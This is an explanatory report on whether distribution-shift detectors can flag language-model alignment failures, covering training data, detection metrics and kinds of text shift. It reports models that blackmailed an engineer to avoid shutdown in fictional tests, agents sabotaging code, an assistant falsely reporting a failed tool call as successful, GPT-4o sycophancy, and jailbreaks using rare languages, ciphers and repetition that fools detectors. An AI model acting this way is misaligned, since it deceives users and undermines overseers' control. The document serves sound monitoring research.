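# Can distribution-shift detectors warn when a language model's alignment training stops generalizing?

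## Safety training, distribution shift and how a detector is scored

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it in two broad stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Alignment training then teaches it to be helpful, honest and harmless, for example, by answering questions, following instructions and refusing to explain how to make a bomb. Alignment training that addresses only harm is usually called safety training. Alignment training covers a limited set of situations, and users then use the model in others that its developers did not foresee.

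Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection uses statistical methods to identify unfamiliar data. A detector gives each new input an OOD score, which is higher the less the input resembles a reference sample of normal data. Data from the same source as the reference sample are called in-distribution (ID). An alignment failure is a response that breaks the standards alignment training is meant to teach. A detector might warn of these failures if they become more common as inputs become less like the reference sample.

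### What alignment training covers

Alignment training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Human writers or another model supply good responses to a set of prompts, and training adjusts the network's weights until it tends to produce similar responses. Preference training comes next, using judgements about which of two or more responses to the same prompt is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes it, thousands of ranked comparisons train a separate reward model to predict human judgement. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable while limiting how much each update can change the network. Direct preference optimization uses no reward model and adjusts the weights directly from the preferred and rejected responses.

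Training after the base model uses far less data than pretraining. The Allen Institute for AI published the data for every training stage of Olmo 3, its family of open models, so the amounts can be compared exactly. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 45 billion tokens for everything after the base model, which is less than 1% of that. Most of those 45 billion tokens have little to do with safety. For the larger of the two reasoning models, safety accounts for 86,224 of the 2,253,916 prompts in supervised fine-tuning, just under 4%, and 11,881 of the 200,000 in preference training. The last stage, reinforcement learning, uses about 105,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, and has no safety category.

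Pretraining text covers nearly every subject people write about, including poisons and fraud. Safety training teaches the model how to respond to a small part of that range, using some tens of thousands of prompts, which in Olmo's case come from three public collections. Developers rely on the model to generalize the trained behaviour to cases that the training left out. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) treats this generalization as an assumption of current alignment methods that has often failed.

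Anthropic has described such a failure in its own models. In 2025 its researchers tested models from several companies as autonomous agents in fictional dilemmas, and some of them blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether training had rewarded this behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, and concluded that it was largely due to a gap in the training. Nearly all of the harmlessness training had consisted of chat, without the software tools that an agent uses. They think that outside that setting, the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. Two of their experiments fit this account. Misbehaviour became more frequent when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The model also improved faster on the agent tests when the researchers added tool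 definitions and more varied system prompts to the old chat exercises, even though the user's requests stayed the same and the tools were of no use for them. These additions changed the form of the input (covariate shift) rather than its content (semantic shift).

How often a model misbehaves depends on what it learned from its training examples as well as how far the situation is from them. In the same experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts very similar to the test, in each of which the assistant declined to misbehave, and the misbehaviour rate fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on a small set of conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice looks much less like the test, yet it lowered the rate about as much as the best test-like data, with one twenty-eighth as many tokens. Distance still mattered for Claude Sonnet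 4.5, which was trained on test-like scenarios. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

Earlier training also affects how alignment fine-tuning generalizes. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two models on different documents, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The two models generalized to different values. A detector that compares only the text of an input with the fine-tuning data would give both models the same score, even on an input where only one of them behaves as intended. Better training has not removed the need for detection. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) document frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud while working as agents.

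### How a detector raises an alarm

To build a detector, a developer starts with a reference set, a sample of data that the developer regards as normal. The developer fits the detector to this sample, for instance by recording the average and spread of some measurements taken on each conversation. The detector then computes a score *S*(*x*) for each new case *x*, and the system raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold *t*. The action that follows an alarm is decided separately; the system may block the response, send the conversation to a human reviewer or just keep a record.

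The reference set determines what counts as unusual, and very little is unusual compared with a pretraining corpus of several trillion tokens. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that models learn which behaviour is acceptable mostly after pretraining, so the much smaller body of data from that later stage is the right reference set. Their benchmark, MOOD, follows this reasoning. Outsiders would struggle to do the same for commercial models, whose alignment data, unlike Olmo's, are rarely public.

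Many deployed systems already include another kind of monitor called a guard model, such as Llama Guard or WildGuard. A guard model is a separate classifier, often itself a language model, that judges whether a prompt or a whole conversation is safe. It learns from labelled examples of both safe and unsafe conversations, whereas an OOD detector in the sense used here needs only normal examples. The labels give the guard model a definition of harm, which the OOD detector lacks. But they cover only the kinds of harm that somebody thought to label, so a guard model can also fail to generalize to other kinds.

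### Three ways to measure performance

Any threshold trades missed failures against false alarms. Feng and colleagues fix the false alarms first. They choose the threshold *t*<sub>α</sub> at which a share α of safe, in-distribution conversations score too high:

P( *S*(*x*) > *t*<sub>α</sub> | *x* safe ) = α

Recall at that false positive rate is the share of unsafe conversations that score above the same threshold, P( *S*(*x*) > *t*<sub>α</sub> | *x* unsafe ). Their main results use α = 1%.

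The research literature more often reports AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. It has a simple reading: the chance that a random OOD case scores higher than a random ID case. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) writes it with half credit for ties, where *S*⁺ is the score of the OOD case and *S*⁻ that of the ID case:

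AUROC = P( *S*⁺ > *S*⁻ ) + ½ P( *S*⁺ = *S*⁻ )

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A third measure, FPR@95, fixes recall instead of the false positive rate. It sets the threshold low enough to catch 95% of the target cases and reports the share of normal cases flagged by mistake, so lower is better. Comparing results across papers requires checking the definition, because some papers, including that same survey, reverse the roles and report the share of OOD cases the detector misses when it accepts 95% of normal ones.

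All three measures work equally well with "unsafe" and "safe" in place of "OOD" and "ID", and for alignment failures that is the version that counts. Take ten safe and ten unsafe conversations with these invented scores:

| Conversations | OOD scores, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Safe | 12, 15, 18, 21, 24, 27, 30, 36, 45, 70 |
| Unsafe | 20, 28, 33, 40, 48, 55, 62, 74, 81, 90 |

If the developer will accept false alarms on one in ten safe conversations, the threshold can be 45, because only the safe conversation at 70 scores higher. Six of the ten unsafe conversations also score above 45, so recall at a 10% false positive rate is 60%. AUROC compares each unsafe conversation with each safe one. The unsafe conversation scores higher in 81 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.81. FPR@95 is the false positive rate when the threshold is low enough to catch at least 95% of the unsafe conversations.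 With only ten unsafe conversations, that means catching all ten, which requires a threshold just below 20. Seven of the ten safe conversations also score above that threshold, so FPR@95 is 70%.

AUROC can hide a detector's poor performance at low false positive rates. If the two highest safe scores were 95 and 96 instead of 45 and 70, perhaps because two harmless users wrote something very odd, AUROC would fall from 0.81 to 0.72. Recall at a 10% false positive rate would fall from 60% to zero, because no unsafe conversation scores above 95. Whether a monitor is usable on all of a company's traffic depends on how it scores the few strangest safe conversations, which have little effect on AUROC. *GOLD* (2025) adds that AUROC can look too optimistic when the target cases are rare, as alignment failures generally are.

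Ten safe conversations are also far too few to measure recall at a 1% false positive rate, since a single false alarm is 10%. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does not report that figure for test sets with fewer than 100 negative cases. Even with 100, the threshold would depend on one conversation. Feng and colleagues have 2,160 safe conversations, so a 1% rate corresponds to about 22 false alarms.

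### Before the response, after it, and over many conversations

A warning can come at three different times, and the evidence for one does not carry over to the others.

The earliest point is before the model responds, when the detector has only the prompt. It then has to forecast failure, which is hard. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave 6,000 prompts to seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, none of them new or large, and had another model judge whether each response complied with a malicious request. Two human annotators who checked a sample agreed with this judge at least 92% of the time. About 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 3.66% of the responses were harmful, and the prompt's label matched the response's label in 50.46% of cases. That figure partly reflects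 the mix of prompts, many of which tried to inject rogue instructions rather than directly request something dangerous. The differences between models are better evidence of the difficulty. At least one model failed on 509 prompts, but all seven failed on only 18 of those, and exactly one failed on 159. A score that depends only on the prompt is the same for every model, so it cannot predict failures that differ between models.

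Later, the detector can read the whole conversation, including the response. Most guard models perform best at this stage. When Mishra and colleagues gave WildGuard the response as well as the prompt, without retraining it, its area under the precision-recall curve (a measure better suited to rare targets) rose from 0.041 to 0.615. By then the failure has already happened, so the system can still withhold the response from the user, but it has not predicted the failure. MOOD belongs in this category because Feng and colleagues score complete conversations. Three of their seven sets of failures pair ordinary prompts with unusual responses, such as extreme flattery of the user, so a detector that saw only the prompt would have nothing unusual to detect.

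The distinction between forecasting and detection becomes a little less clear once the model starts to write. *ForeSight* (2026) aims to predict whether the finished response will be harmful from the network's internal state after a single token, which is effectively a forecast. Mishra and colleagues found that classifiers reached about 85–95% of their full performance after reading 30% of the response, so a system could stop a bad answer partway through.

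Finally, a monitor can look for drift, a lasting change over many conversations. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) treats this as change-point detection. Each conversation gets a score, a running statistic *W* summarizes the scores so far, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time *W* exceeds a limit *b*. A higher limit reduces false alarms but delays detection. In a simulated question-answering task in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), the true error risk passed the permitted level at step 280 and the alarm came at around step 500, which was still earlier than with the method the paper aimed to improve.

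Language models give worse answers when prompts drift away from their training data. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) fine-tuned 81 models on real user prompts and tested them on prompts from later months, other groups of users or other places. On average, these models lost 73% of head-to-head comparisons with models whose training data came from the same setting as the test. The comparisons measured the quality of the answers, not their safety. A drift alarm also describes the traffic as a whole, so it gives a developer reason to test the model again but doesn't identify which conversation will go wrong.

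### The question in exact form

Let *F* be the event that the model's response is an alignment failure, and let *S* be the OOD score. For *S* to give a useful warning, P(*F* | *S* = *s*) should rise with *s* over at least most of its range. At a threshold *t* that produces a tolerable number of alarms, P(*F* | *S* > *t*) should also exceed the overall failure rate P(*F*) by enough to justify acting. If the warning is meant to be a forecast, *S* can depend only on the prompt and the model's internal state as it reads the prompt, not on anything the model writes afterward.

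A high AUROC for telling OOD from ID data establishes neither condition. A detector might separate legal contracts from casual chat perfectly, but its score would be worthless as a safety warning if the model refused dangerous requests equally well in both. The common scores may not even measure distribution shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues from experiments with image classifiers that these scores measure atypical features or uncertain predictions, and that neither is the same as coming from a different distribution.

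The prompt-only results of Mishra and colleagues give a rough standard for how much would be enough. They fine-tuned five classifiers on labelled examples of harmful and harmless responses, then withheld the response at test time. Four of the five still caught 59–67% of the harmful cases, and 46–49% of their alarms were correct, against a base rate of 3.56%. Failure was therefore about thirteen times as likely as usual when one of these classifiers raised an alarm, though more than half of the alarms were false. Unlike an OOD detector, these classifiers were trained on labelled failures.

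## Kinds of shift in text: near and far, covariate and semantic

An input can differ from the reference set in its wording, in what it asks for, or in both. Detectors that catch one kind of change often miss the other, so performance on one kind of shift doesn't reliably predict performance on the rest. Researchers developed the usual categories of shift for classifiers, mostly of images, and these categories need some adjustment for a model that writes text.

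### From labels to open-ended responses

A classifier takes an input *x* and picks a label *y* from a fixed list. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, define two shifts by comparing the training data with the data that arrive later. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right label for a given input does not:

P<sub>train</sub>(*x*) ≠ P<sub>test</sub>(*x*), while P<sub>train</sub>(*y* | *x*) = P<sub>test</sub>(*y* | *x*)

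In a semantic shift, the new inputs belong to classes that the training data lacked, so the two sets of labels *Y* do not overlap:

*Y*<sub>train</sub> ∩ *Y*<sub>test</sub> = ∅

Li and colleagues use the example of a network that has learned to tell cats from dogs. For this network, a cartoon of a cat is a covariate shift, while a picture of an aeroplane is a semantic shift because neither label fits it. The boundary between the two depends on what the network learned. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky point out that a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles may in effect separate animals from vehicles, in which case a cat could count either as a new class or as an unfamiliar-looking animal.

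A chat model has no list of labels. It can write something in reply to any prompt, and most prompts have many acceptable replies, so the question becomes whether the right response stays the same in substance. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, offer a notation that carries over fairly well. They divide the features of a text, φ(*x*), into semantic features φ<sub>s</sub>, which bear on the label, and background features φ<sub>b</sub>, which do not:

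φ(*x*) = [φ<sub>s</sub>(*x*); φ<sub>b</sub>(*x*)], with p(φ<sub>b</sub>(*x*) | *y*) = p(φ<sub>b</sub>(*x*))

In a review, "beautifully" is a semantic feature because it helps show whether the reviewer was pleased, while "movie" and "book" are background features. Moving from film reviews to book reviews is therefore mostly a background shift, another name for covariate shift. For a safety-trained model, the closest equivalent to a label is the decision whether to help or refuse, and the background is the prompt's language, tone and layout.

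A user might ask in Swahili how to build a bomb when the safety training covered that request only in English. The prompt shares hardly a word with the training examples, but the right response is still a refusal, so this is a large covariate shift. According to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), language models cope with mild covariate shifts because their training data are varied, but their performance can drop abruptly when the language changes or the jargon becomes very specialized.

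Operating tools is a semantic shift for a model whose safety training consisted of answering or refusing questions, because it is a new kind of task. In the training conversations of Feng and colleagues' MOOD benchmark, every call that the assistant makes to outside software succeeds. In a test example, a call to add "buy groceries" to a to-do list fails, and the assistant tells the user that it worked. The assistant should report the error, but practice at refusing dangerous requests does not teach it to do so. Tools do not always make a shift semantic. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the unused tool definitions changed only the form of the input.

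No detector of unusual inputs can catch concept shift as textbooks define it, where P(*y* | *x*) changes while P(*x*) stays the same. For example, if a medicine turns out to be dangerous, the right answer to a question about it changes, but users go on asking in the same words, so a score computed from those words stays the same. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration* (Tian, Shen and colleagues, 2021) starts from this definition but loosens it for images, where such pure cases are rare, by allowing P(*x*) to change slightly.

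Form and content are also less independent in safety than the notation of Arora and colleagues requires. Few people put a harmless question into a cipher, so the cipher is some evidence about what the user wants. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that dividing form cleanly from content is a simplification.

Little text is new to a large pretrained model, so *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) begins with a small one, for which it is clear what counts as unfamiliar. The researchers trained this model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no spelling mistakes. Typos are therefore new to the model, and the researchers could set the size of the shift by choosing what share of the words to misspell. They then treated unusual language styles and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) as other kinds of OOD input.

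### Near and far

Researchers also sort OOD data by their distance from the reference data, but disagree on how to measure it. Li and colleagues call data near-OOD if they resemble the reference data in some way and far-OOD if they are more distinct. In *COOkeD* (2025), which concerns images, near-OOD data differ only in content and far-OOD data differ in style as well. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) makes the same distinction for text. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023), Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues count a change in either content or background as near-OOD, and only text from an entirely different distribution as far-OOD.

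These differences can change whether a dataset counts as OOD. Jelenić and colleagues train a classifier on film reviews, test it on Yelp reviews of businesses, and call the Yelp reviews near-OOD. The definition in *COOkeD* counts familiar classes in a new style as in-distribution, so it would not classify the Yelp reviews as OOD.

Tian and colleagues propose two scales of shift, one for style and one for meaning, because they argue that a single scale of difficulty hides what has changed. Compared with the image collection CIFAR-10, noisy copies of its pictures differ in style, pictures of new objects differ in meaning, and photographs of house numbers differ in both. Some earlier work used difficulty alone, calling data near-OOD if detectors struggled with them. That definition is also circular if the aim is to find out whether near-OOD data are harder to detect.

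Far-OOD text has been easy to detect with language models since at least 2023, when *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* reported near-perfect detection at every model size without fine-tuning. On near-OOD text, only the 65-billion-parameter model did well without fine-tuning, though fine-tuning helped considerably. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) found that a score from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model separated the two text sources almost perfectly in every far-OOD comparison. One common reference set in this work is 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online forum posts on 20 topics, and telling forum posts from another kind of text is not a demanding test.

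Near-OOD text is still hard to detect in 2026. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* scores how a language model's internal features follow one another from layer to layer, and this works much less well when the new text shares the style of the old. On CLINC150, a set of requests to a virtual assistant sorted into 150 narrow intents, the method could not reliably separate in-domain intents from out-of-domain ones, because the features were too coarse to distinguish them. Li and colleagues show the same problem in a small image network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The network never had to learn to tell dogs from cats, so it represented dogs much as it did cats, and a detector based on distance in its feature space reached an AUROC of only 0.537.

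Many dangerous requests are near-OOD in this sense. For example, a question about which household chemicals are unsafe to mix shares most of its words with a question about how to mix them to hurt someone, and both fit the style of everyday chat. Near-perfect scores on far-OOD benchmarks are weak evidence that a detector can tell such requests apart.

### Which detectors notice which shift

Arora and colleagues compared two families of detector on 14 pairs of English datasets, using one dataset in each pair as the reference and the other as OOD data. Calibration methods use a classifier's confidence, here the probability it assigns to its top label, and treat low confidence as a sign of OOD input. Density methods fit a language model to the reference text and score new text by perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under that model.

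The notation above predicts which family should do better. By Bayes' rule, a classifier's probability for a label depends on how likely the text is under that label. Background features are equally likely under every label, so they cancel:

p(*y* | *x*) ∝ p(φ<sub>s</sub>(*x*) | *y*) p(*y*)

A good classifier's confidence should therefore change little when the background changes. Perplexity depends on the whole text, so a change in either background or meaning should affect it, but other influences can hide the effect of a small change in meaning.

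The results largely followed the prediction. The density method won on 11 of the 12 pairs with a background shift, with an average AUROC of 0.88 against 0.67 for the confidence method. The confidence method won on both pairs with a semantic shift. When Arora and colleagues varied the shifts, the density method improved as they added longer stretches of unrelated text, and the confidence method improved as they moved more news categories out of the reference set. The table gives AUROC for some of the pairs, including four from a further group of challenge datasets built to expose weaknesses in classifiers. MNLI and RTE contain pairs of sentences, and the classifier has to decide whether the second follows from the first.

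| Shift | Reference data | New data | Density | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Five most common news categories | The other 36 categories | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Semantic | Four classes of Wikipedia text | The other ten classes | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| Background | Film reviews (SST-2) | Yelp business reviews | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| Background | MNLI | RTE | 0.680 | 0.765 |
| Challenge, semantic | Film reviews (IMDB) | The same reviews, minimally edited to reverse the verdict | 0.535 | 0.637 |
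| Challenge, background | MNLI | Sentence pairs built from templates | 0.983 | 0.550 |
| Challenge, background | MNLI | Repetitive phrase added to the first sentence | 0.196 | 0.516 |
| Challenge, semantic | MNLI | One word replaced by its opposite | 0.045 | 0.553 |

Both methods generally failed on the challenge data. The density method scored below 0.5 on six of the eight sets, which means that it usually rated the new examples as more normal than the reference data. The confidence method scored no higher than 0.758 on any set. Arora and colleagues attribute the worst cases to repetition, because language models give high probability to text that repeats itself, and one of the sets adds "and true is true" five times to a sentence. They warn that an attacker could use repetition to fool this kind of detector. The challenge data did differ detectably from the normal data. A simple classifier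 that counted words scored at least 0.97 on all seven sets derived from sentence pairs, but it had been trained on examples of both kinds of data, which a real detector would not have in advance.

In these tests, a detector could have a high AUROC whether or not the classifier's accuracy fell. On the Yelp reviews, accuracy rose slightly, from 93.8% to 94.4%, while the density method flagged the reviews almost perfectly. On another pair, where the density method's AUROC was a similar 0.946, accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points. Confidence scores poorly as a detector on the Yelp pair only because AUROC counts every Yelp review as OOD. The classifier's high confidence correctly indicated that it was still accurate on those reviews.

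These results are from 2021, and most come from models with about 110 million parameters. In a check with larger models, the confidence method closed most of its gap on a background shift, perhaps because a larger classifier also picks up background features. The finding about semantic shift has less evidence behind it than the one about background shift, because it comes from only two semantic pairs, both about sorting text by topic.

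Jelenić and colleagues found a similar division in 2023 with a detector of a different kind, which they call BLOOD. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, turns each input into a list of numbers and revises the list layer by layer. BLOOD measures how sharply the next layer's numbers would change if the current ones moved slightly. If *h*<sub>l</sub> is the list at layer *l*, and *J*<sub>l</sub> is the matrix of derivatives of the next layer's numbers with respect to it, the score is the sum of the squared entries of that matrix:

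φ<sub>l</sub>(*x*) = ‖ *J*<sub>l</sub>(*h*<sub>l</sub>) ‖²

(This φ is unrelated to the features above.) Computing the full matrix is slow, so BLOOD draws random vectors *v* and *w* and averages (*w*ᵀ*J*<sub>l</sub>*v*)² over 50 draws, which gives an unbiased estimate. The method is based on the idea that training smooths the steps between layers more for familiar inputs than for others. The effect is strongest in the upper layers, which fine-tuning changes most. The version that uses only the last step usually worked best.

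On far-OOD text, this version reached AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.99 across eight datasets and two models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. The near-OOD results were much weaker. The semantic shift test used half of the topics in 20 Newsgroups as the reference set and the other half as OOD data. BLOOD scored 0.616 with RoBERTa and 0.625 with ELECTRA, below plain confidence at 0.695 and 0.632. On the background shift from film reviews to Yelp, BLOOD beat confidence, scoring 0.627 and 0.594 against 0.543 and 0.430. Jelenić and colleagues suspect that confidence scored so low because Yelp reviews are longer and contain more clues, which makes the classifier more confident on the new data than on the old.

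Arora and colleagues used perplexity to separate the same two collections of reviews, with an AUROC of 0.987. So a shift that looks difficult to detect with one detector can be nearly trivial with another, which supports Tian and colleagues' objection to defining nearness by difficulty.

### Detectors of new content that react to new form

Developers of image detectors usually want them to pick out new kinds of object and ignore changes in style, because a good classifier should handle a familiar object in a new style. *ClusterMine* (2025) still states this as the ideal. Two studies of image classifiers found that popular detectors fell far short of it.

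In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) trained a small network on MNIST's handwritten digits and tested whether detectors could spot images of letters and clothing. With only MNIST digits as normal data, the classifier's confidence gave AUROCs of 0.888 for letters and 0.994 for clothing. A score based only on the image statistics in the network's first layer, which capture style and hardly any meaning, reached 0.998 or better on both tasks, so a detector could pass this standard test without recognizing digits. When the researchers added digits from other sources, such as photographs of house numbers, to the normal data, the confidence AUROCs fell to 0.325 and 0.397. A letter in the familiar style now usually looked more normal than a digit from the wider set.

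To remove the influence of style, they estimate the probability of an image's high-level features, divide it by the probability of its low-level style features, and use the logarithm of the result. On the harder test, this raised the AUROC to 0.967 for letters and 0.802 for clothing. On the original test, the AUROC for clothing was 0.950, lower than with plain confidence, because the method discards style, which is useful evidence when the OOD images look different.

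Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tried to separate the two shifts in larger image classifiers. They selected and checked by hand 31,807 photographs of 637 kinds of object that were absent from the training set but came from the same source. They then tested nine detectors on 13 networks. When the normal data consisted of sketches of familiar objects, all nine scored below 0.5, from 0.263 to 0.464, meaning that they usually ranked the sketches as more unusual than photographs of new objects. Plain confidence scored highest. With ordinary photographs as the normal data, no detector beat plain confidence by as much as 0.01. Zooming in on one picture of an ostrich left the classifier with 98% confidence in the right answer but moved the picture much closer to the OOD end of several detectors' rankings.

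When the task was instead to detect images that the classifier got wrong for any reason, plain confidence beat all eight of the more elaborate detectors in every comparison.

Both studies concern images, and the ideal they start from does not transfer directly to alignment. An image classifier should recognize a cat in any style, so an alarm about style alone is a false alarm. A safety-trained model should also refuse a dangerous request in any language, but its training may not have carried over, and in that case the developer needs to know about the change of form. A detector that reports such changes will also flag harmless users. One detector in MOOD, for example, flagged almost all ordinary conversations in Swahili. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which changes of form the safety training generalizes to, and a sample of normal inputs does not contain that information.

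### Whether one detector could catch every shift

Learning theory's results on whether out-of-distribution detection can be learned in general are mostly negative. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves that no algorithm can learn the task under certain conditions, then identifies practical settings where those conditions fail and learning is possible. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) further characterizes when detection is learnable and when it isn't.

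In their setting, the algorithm sees samples of ID data only. At test time, a share α of the inputs is OOD, and the risk is the overall error rate:

risk = (1 − α) × (share of ID inputs flagged) + α × (share of OOD inputs missed)

Some errors are unavoidable when the same input can come from either the ID or the OOD distribution. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that OOD detection can be impossible even when the two distributions never produce the same input, because any finite sample is compatible with infinitely many pairs of ID and OOD distributions. An algorithm must either flag almost everything it hasn't seen, including much normal data, or miss OOD data for some of those pairs. No algorithm can guarantee a risk below α(1 − α) for all of them, where α is the fraction of inputs that are OOD. If one input in a hundred is OOD, that limit is 0.0099, slightly below the 0.01 risk of a detector that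 never raises an alarm.

Extra assumptions can make OOD detection possible. Far-OOD detection, as Garov and Chaudhuri define it, assumes that every OOD input lies more than a known distance τ from all ID data. The algorithm can then draw a ball of radius τ around each training example and accept whatever falls inside, since no OOD input can be there. With enough examples, the balls cover nearly all of the ID data, but no fixed number of examples is enough in every case unless the ID data also lie within a region of known size. Near-OOD detection needs a different assumption, such as that the probability of the ID data changes smoothly from point to point, so that ID data become rare close to the border.

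Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work in practice because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties of this sort, and because the theorems concern the worst case. This explanation is reasonable for ordinary traffic but weaker for jailbreaks, because an attacker can keep changing a prompt until the detector fails. There is also no obvious reason to expect a gap of any fixed size between safe and unsafe conversations, since changing one word can turn a harmless request into a dangerous one. A gap might still exist in a model's internal features, but only if training encouraged the model to represent the difference, which it did not do for the network that confused dogs with cats.

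## Why an unusual input and an unsafe response are different things

An unusual input does not always get an unsafe response, and a familiar input does not always get a safe one. Language models have produced all four combinations:

| | Safe response | Unsafe response |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | Three models refuse every request in a well-known public set of harmful requests | GPT-4o flatters users in everyday chats and encourages impulsive decisions |
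| **Unusual input** | Five models give no harmful responses to requests translated into rare languages | A model whose safety training consisted almost entirely of chat resorts to blackmail when it works as an agent |

Suppose a detector flags every unusual input and nothing else. It is correct when an unusual input gets an unsafe response and when a familiar input gets a safe one. It raises a false alarm when the model responds safely to an unusual input, and it misses every unsafe response to a familiar input. Its usefulness therefore depends on how many conversations fall into each of these four cases.

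### Failures on unusual inputs

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations of why jailbreaks work, and researchers still use both. In mismatched generalization, a model's abilities extend further than its safety training. Pretraining may teach a model enough of a rare language or a text encoding to understand a harmful request, while safety training teaches it to refuse such requests only in plain English. In competing objectives, training gives the model aims that can conflict, such as following instructions and avoiding harm, and an attacker words the request so that the model follows instructions at the expense of avoiding harm. Only mismatched generalization depends on an unusual input. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) keeps both categories and adds the hypothesis that attacks a model resists one at a time may succeed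 in combination, because the combination takes the input further from the safety training.

Results for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, fit the first explanation. In *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) compared several attacks on six models, using harmful requests from the public benchmark HarmBench. GPT-3.5 gave harmful responses to 64% of the requests when they were translated into rare languages, and to 44.5% when the attack used ciphers.

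Kutasov and colleagues traced a more recent failure of the same kind, blackmail by models in fictional tests, to chat-only safety training. That training had been sufficient while people used the models mostly for chat, but not once the models worked as agents. When Anthropic published the tests in 2025, it had seen no sign of such behaviour in real deployments.

### Unusual inputs that cause no failure

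The translated requests that worked on GPT-3.5 failed completely on the other five models Ren and colleagues tested: GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3. The ciphers worked on at most 10% of requests. A detector fitted to ordinary English chat would presumably give a translated request the same high score whichever model received it, but that score would have been a correct warning for only one of the six models.

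The newer models may have improved because they generalize better from English safety training, or because their developers added translated requests to the training data. The success rates do not show which explanation is right. If the developers did add translated requests, those requests are no longer OOD for the newer models, and a detector with an up-to-date reference set should not flag them.

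Kutasov and colleagues have clearer evidence of safe behaviour far from the training examples. They trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, and on fictional stories about AIs that act well. The stories were not about blackmail or the other situations in the tests, and many described ordinary difficult conversations with users. Even so, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, a drop of about 70%, although 19% is still far too high.

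Some unusual inputs are harmless. Feng and colleagues machine-translated safe conversations into Swahili, and one of their detectors flagged almost all of them.

### Failures in ordinary conversations

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update changed the model, but nothing suggests that ChatGPT's users, about 500 million a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had begun to write differently.

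OpenAI thinks the problem arose because several changes to the training together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable responses. So the failure came from training that rewarded the wrong behaviour, not from a situation that the training had left out.

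OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and released the update anyway. It began a full rollback on the Monday, three days after the rollout finished. A detector that scores only prompts would have given the same results before and after the update. One that also scores responses, using the earlier version's responses as its reference set, might have detected the change in tone.

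Models can also give harmful answers to harmful requests in natural wording. *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues, 2024) started with 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, another public benchmark. GPT-4o, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 72B refused all 100, perhaps because the requests were in their training data. The researchers then used language models to write about 1,000 natural questions related to each request, without instructing them to get around any safeguard. For 89 to 91 of the 100 requests, depending on the model, the model gave a harmful response to at least one related question.

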